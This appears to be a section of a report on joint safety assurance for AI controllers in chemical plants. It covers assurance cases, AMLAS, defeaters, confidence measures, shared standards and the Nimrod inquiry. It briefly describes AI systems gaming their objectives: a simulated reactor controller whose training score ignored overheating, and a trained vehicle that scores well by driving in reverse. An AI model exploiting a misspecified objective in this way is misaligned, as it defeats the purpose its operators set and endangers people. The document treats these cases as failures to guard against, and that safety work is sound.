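Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. An engineering definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems tend to seek power, as well as proposals for licensing powerful models. It could also keep the people who do this work out of policy discussions and let companies claim a commitment to safety while ignoring their findings.

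This is a good argument against a definition, but joint assurance doesn't need one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't dispute the weaker claim that AI developers should apply lessons from safety engineering. A joint team at a reactor would also meet their test, since it aims to reduce harm from AI. Their concern becomes more relevant as plants adopt AI agents, because they think traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous, agentic AI. A team that included only people trained in HAZOP and fault trees might overlook such harm.

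The two fields have also learned some of the same lessons separately. *The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, a forum post by a practitioner, recommends writing specifications as if the system will take them literally and ignore what the designer meant. AI researchers study the same problem under the name "reward misspecification". The simulated reactor controller, whose training score had no term for overheating, is an example of the problem that either group could recognise.

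Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, argues that AI companies weaken the meaning of established safety terms. An AI company might, for example, call a set of benchmark results a "safety case" without defining a hazard, a tolerable level of risk or an operating domain. Cooperation could make this worse if engineers adopted the looser meanings to avoid conflict. A joint team can reduce this danger by agreeing at the start to use the definitions in the plant's safety standard. A chemical company could enforce that in a contract more easily than a regulator could impose it on the whole AI industry.

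Another objection is that engineers may not need AI specialists. The textbook chapter *Safety* advises designers to treat machine-learned models as unreliable components, and Bloomfield and Rushby would surround them with independent safeguards. But someone still has to estimate how unreliable the component is, because that affects how strong the safeguards must be. An AI specialist is also more likely to ask whether two networks learned from the same data.

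Joint work also takes more time. If a HAZOP team of six meets for ten days, adding an AI specialist and a security expert raises the effort from 60 person-days to 80. Johnson and Kelly point out that projects often have unequal numbers of safety and security engineers, so the smaller group can't attend every meeting. They suggest separate teams with planned exchanges, which is a sensible answer. The specialists could attend the sessions on the learned controller and its connections, and skip those on the relief valve. A tool that only forecasts pump maintenance may need just a short review.

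Coldicutt and colleagues found that companies are under pressure to deploy quickly, which could make the delay harder to accept. For a controller that saves steam, waiting mainly costs money. If the AI would prevent accidents, a long review could lead to deaths, so assessors should compare the delay with the harm the existing plant causes.

Joint work could also leave nobody clearly responsible. If the AI specialist assumes that the trip will catch any mistake, and the trip's engineer assumes that the AI rarely makes one, both might approve the plant without anyone checking the two systems together. Coldicutt and colleagues describe a related problem after driverless-car accidents, where it can be unclear who was responsible and whether users had enough information to foresee the failure. The usual remedy is to make one named person responsible for the conclusion about the whole plant, while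 each specialist remains responsible for a stated part of the evidence. Who must pay after an accident still depends on contracts and law.

### Has anyone measured the benefit?

None of these works reports a controlled comparison between joint and separate teams. Farahmand offers a worked example, and the National Academies' findings are the judgement of an expert committee. Edinburgh Futures Institute credits mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and others with developing algorithm-auditing tools and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. This shows that such teams can produce useful methods, but the institute doesn't compare these methods with what computer scientists would have produced alone.

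Researchers could measure the benefit of joint assurance with a design exercise. They would plant 20 hazards in the drawings and software of a fictional reactor, including some that take more than one kind of expertise to notice. Half of the groups would review the design jointly, and the other half would give each specialist a separate part. If the separate groups found 12 hazards on average and the joint groups found 15, with a standard deviation of 3 for both, about 16 groups of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both kinds of group would need the same number of working hours, because joint groups might otherwise find more hazards just by searching longer.

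## What shared standards and evidence would a joint approach need?

A joint team needs one safety argument that the process engineer, the AI specialist and the security expert can all read and challenge. Engineers already set out such arguments in assurance cases, which researchers have adapted to learned components. But a good case also relies on rules that no single company can set, such as which changes to a neural network invalidate the evidence for its safety.

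### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case connects claims to evidence through an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, such as "the trip closes the feed valve when the tank reaches 160 °C". Evidence, such as a log of valve tests, establishes facts. The argument shows why the evidence supports the claim, and how smaller claims together support a larger one. The top claim covers the whole plant, and in this example it is that the tank bursts less than once in 500,000 years on average.

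Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate what a team measured from what it wants to conclude. If a valve closed in all 40 tests with water, the team still needs a reason to think that the valve handles the real feed as it handles water before concluding that it will close during a runaway reaction. A side-claim states the conditions that a step in the argument depends on. If a team argues that a reactor is safe because the team has dealt with nine hazards, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards and that the team has also considered the nine in combination.

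Specialists call a recorded doubt about any of this a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt that there may be turbulence higher up. The team must answer the doubt, change the design, or openly accept the risk that remains.

Gohar and colleagues used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for recording a doubt. The record should include who raised the doubt, what they know about the subject, which part of the system it concerns, what risk remains, and what would reopen the question. It should also preserve rejected objections, because later reviewers can learn from them. Gohar and colleagues found no agreed standard for such records.

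### From the plant's requirements to the network's

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds an assurance case for a learned component in six stages. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, take the system's hazards and acceptable risk as given, so somebody else has to do the HAZOP first. Suppose the company trains a network to forecast the tank's temperature ten minutes ahead and warn the operator. The stages would be:

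1. Scoping: the team decides which of the plant's safety requirements the network must help to meet. If a conventional alarm gives the same warning, the network can carry less of the burden.
2. Safety requirements: the team turns this into something measurable. For example, the forecast may be at most 2 °C too low when the tank is above 130 °C, even if a sensor has drifted by 1 °C.
3. Data: the team specifies what the data must contain and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
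4. Learning: developers train and compare candidate networks, and record why they chose one.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test or prove each requirement, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: the team tests the network in the plant, checks that its assumptions still hold, and logs its errors. It repeats this stage for every update.

At each stage, the team also fills in a ready-made pattern of argument, and together these form the case.

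The second stage depends most on cooperation. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for 30 is less dangerous than mistaking it for 70. Similarly, a forecast that is too high causes a needless alarm, but one that is too low can leave the operator without a warning. An AI specialist asked only to minimise the average error would treat both errors alike.

Process engineers can also spot gaps in the data. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). A reactor's records might be just as unbalanced if the plant had rarely restarted in winter.

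Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a complete AMLAS safety case for a network that detects pedestrians and triggers a car's emergency brake. They chose a minimal operating domain, but the case was still large because AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence. They also found that the formula for choosing between candidate networks contained safety decisions, so the whole team had to agree on it.

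The case covers a car that exists only in a simulator, and it excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated images are especially weak as negative examples, the images that show the network what is not a pedestrian. The case therefore gives little evidence that the car would avoid braking for harmless objects on a real street.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that AMLAS relies on manual work and focuses on the period before deployment. A company that retrained its network every month would have to go through the deployment stage twelve times a year.

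### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples, whereas a reactor controller may learn by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for this kind of learning. Such a controller produces its own data by acting, so the third stage yields three plans, for training, internal tests and verification, instead of three datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

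The requirements also apply to sequences of actions, because nobody can judge the opening of a single valve on its own. Imrie and colleagues warn against relying on the training score. A delivery vehicle with a good score, for instance, might have learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load.

Their worked example is a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones:

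| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Verification, random starts (500 runs) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Runs with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed its developers' tests, but the verification team found that it spent too long in unsafe zones when it started near the obstacle. This illustrates why the developers shouldn't write all the tests. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage.

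The example also shows that a tidy assurance case can contain gaps and errors. The limit of 20 steps applies to each run, so an average of 15.9 doesn't show that every run met it. A result of 60.2% in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true success rate of only 58%. Two of the printed formulas are wrong. One would reward the vehicle for collisions, and the other mixes up reaching the goal with hitting the obstacle, so it requires a collision in at least 60% of runs. The results suggest the software itself was correct, but a reviewer who checked only that each stage had its documents would have missed both errors.

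Imrie and colleagues also mention a safety case for a component trained by trial and error on a physical test vehicle. The safety case used only three of the AMLAS stages and was started after the component had been built. None of these examples comes from a chemical plant or a power grid.

### How sure is sure enough?

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask teams to search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. The aim is what they call indefeasible confidence, meaning that the team has examined all credible doubts so thoroughly that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubt may remain, as long as the team has identified it and shown that it doesn't matter.

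Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by comparing how likely it would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A month of normal running without trouble provides almost no evidence that the reactor controller handles restarts safely, because a controller that fails in restarts would probably get through the month as well. Passing 60 restarts in a row is much better evidence. A controller that fails in 5% of restarts would do this only 4.6% of the time, so a controller that almost never fails is about 20 times as likely to pass.

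Combining confidence across a whole case is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in each claim or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. With six claims at 95% each, these methods give an overall confidence of 74% and 70%. With twenty, they give 36% and zero. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the results are always low and hardly depend on the argument (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

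The new method considers why a claim has several parts. If testing would catch 90% of a program's possible faults and a separate analysis would catch 90% of the rest, only 1% would escape both. The second part therefore raises confidence in the claim, whereas multiplying the two figures would have lowered it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about numerical risk estimates. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on low estimates although engineers were worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. But verbal estimates can also mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that people disagreed about what "fair chance" meant before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

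*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure, the proportion of doubts resolved. This seems easy to abuse, since a team that has resolved five doubts out of six could reach nine out of ten by adding and resolving four trivial ones. Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a pass mark either. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

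### A case for the reactor

The design that met the target had an AI controller, a separate alarm, a Simplex monitor and the existing trip. A compact case for it might rest on six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | Who must challenge it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards | HAZOP and STPA records that include the AI's connections | Process engineers | AI and security specialists | A test or near miss reveals a hazard that isn't in the records |
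| The operating domain is clear | Written limits on feed, temperatures and type of operation | Process engineers | AI specialists | The plant leaves the limits and nothing detects it |
| The training data are adequate | Counts of restarts and faults, and a comparison of the simulator with the plant | AI specialists | Process engineers and operators | The controller fails in restarts that the developers never saw |
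| The trip is independent | Wiring diagrams, valve tests and attempted intrusions | Functional safety engineers | Security specialists | One fault or one stolen password disables both the trip and the controller |
| The company controls changes | Records of approved versions and repeated tests | AI specialists | Functional safety engineers | The network in use differs from the approved one |
| Operators can take over | Timed drills with the AI switched off, some at night | Human-factors specialists | Shift operators | Operators miss more than one alarm in ten |

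The team should fill in the last column before it collects the evidence. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

These six claims don't add up to a safe reactor by themselves. The last step needs a side-claim that the safeguards work against every hazard on the list, and for this reactor that isn't true. One hazard from the HAZOP is the build-up of unreacted chemicals in an overcooled tank. Suppose the AI causes this once in ten years. The alarm and the monitor watch for heat, so they react only when the runaway has begun. The trip closes the feed, but the dangerous chemicals are already in the tank. Only the relief valve is left:

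overcooling 0.1 per year × relief valve fails 0.01 = 10⁻³ runaways per year

This is 500 times the target. The earlier calculation left it out because it counted only runaways that start with too little cooling. An automatic device that shuts off the feed when the tank gets too cold would bring the figure down to the target if its probability of failure on demand were 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 range. A process engineer would probably see the danger first, but would need an AI specialist to estimate how likely the controller is to overcool the tank.

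### What shared standards must settle

**Definitions.** The parties to a contract can define terms such as "robustness" for one plant, but an assessor who visits twenty plants needs the same definitions at all of them.

**From a risk target to a requirement.** A developer can't test a network against "one burst in 500,000 years". For the reactor, the team can work backwards, counting only runaways from too little cooling:

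2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (monitor 0.1 × operator 0.1 × relief valve 0.01 × trip 0.009) ≈ 2.2 dangerous controller failures per year

Pump faults and other causes need part of the same allowance, so the controller might get half, or 1.1 dangerous failures per year. This requirement is lenient, and 2.7 years of operation without a dangerous failure would support it. But someone still has to define a dangerous failure, since a bad valve setting that lasts ten seconds does little harm. If the tank normally runs at 120 °C and warms by at most 3 °C per minute, it would take at least six minutes of bad settings to reach the handover at 138 °C. The developer could then test for six-minute episodes instead of single errors. A shared standard should describe how to get from the plant's temperature limit to a failure the developer can test for, because each company would otherwise invent its own method.

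**Failure data.** A useful failure record would give the version of the network, the readings from the minutes before the failure, the type of operation, and the safeguard that acted. Skoglund and colleagues describe faults in their battery network using the same categories used for ordinary sensors: a reading that is out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. Common categories like these would let companies pool their records. Companies would also have to share running hours, which are needed to calculate failure rates.

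**Changes that void evidence.** The rules could follow Eide and Holt in separating changes to the model from changes to its surroundings. For the reactor, they might look like this:

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Tests and proofs for the old network | Trip tests and the model of the reactor |
| New catalyst | Hazard analysis, model of the reactor, and network tests | Failure rates of the trip's hardware |
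| Different make of temperature sensor | Network tests that used the old sensor | Proofs about the valve opening for given readings |
| AI takes over the operator's alarm | The assumption that operators miss one alarm in ten | Tests of the controller |

Eide and Holt suggest approving a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. They would also add every confirmed failure to the tests for the next certification. That seems sensible, but developers could train for those tests, so the assessor should keep some variations of them secret.

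A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose language model may not know how it was trained. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can also update the model outside the company's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one the company assured. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the supplier can't analyse the plant's hazards, because it doesn't know where its model will be used. They compare this with aviation, where the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. A certificate for a language model alone would therefore provide little evidence that a reactor using it is safe.

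The supplier can still provide a fixed version of the model, advance notice of changes, a list of known failures and a description of the training data. If it refuses, the company could use the model only for tasks where an error can't affect safety.

**Assessors.** Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent for more critical networks, up to using a separate organisation. But independence doesn't help if the assessor can't follow the evidence. A practical exam could give candidates a case with planted errors, similar to those in the vehicle example, and count how many they find.

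Progress on these six matters is uneven:

| Matter | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Published guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469, and a draft in TS 22440 | Agreed meanings for words that the two fields use differently |
| From target to requirement | A published specification for cars, and pilots such as SMIRK | A method for industrial plants that depends on the SIL |
| Failure data | Guidance on error logs in AMLAS, and the National Academies' proposal for an independent body | A common format and a way to exchange near misses |
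| Changes | Rules for cars and medical devices, and Eide and Holt's untested proposal | A rule for industrial plants |
| General-purpose models | EU disclosure duties, and voluntary advice on contracts from CISA and its partners | A list of what a plant must know before it relies on a model |
| Assessors | Rules on independence in IEC 61511, and guidance in AMLAS | A recognised test of competence in both fields |

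Shared failure data may be the hardest to arrange, because companies fear losing an advantage or attracting a lawsuit. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents, but a mistake caught by a safety trip would normally not count as one. Engineers would learn the most from these near misses, because they are far more common than accidents. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases that oversight bodies could compare, which might be a useful start.

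### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have dealt with this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. About 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor handed over the safety case.

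The Nimrod case illustrates the general criticism that people who have to argue that something is safe will look for reasons to say so. A company whose controller has run well for four years, as ENEOS's has, could easily start from the same assumption that its system is safe. Chen and colleagues report that engineers sometimes draw safety case diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

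Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and having people who know the equipment write them. Assurance 2.0 goes further by making the search for doubts part of the method. But Chen and colleagues, who use it, still list confirmation bias among its unsolved problems. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records of doubts let people game an audit and project false confidence. It probably helps more to give the job of challenging each claim to someone from another discipline, whose success doesn't depend on the project going ahead.

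Reviewers can also concentrate on the parts of a case that are most likely to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all such failures to requirements that didn't address the hazards, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hadn't allowed for the failure of a single sensor. For the reactor, this suggests spending more time on the list of hazards and whether the safeguards cover them than on the network's test scores.

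Whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws is still largely a matter of opinion. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two examples and left user studies for later. Asking practitioners how they gain confidence doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same evidence about a reactor, with the same planted flaws, and show only one group the assurance case. They should record each assessor's confidence as well as the number of flaws they find, because the worst outcome would be an assurance case that made assessors more confident without helping them find more flaws.
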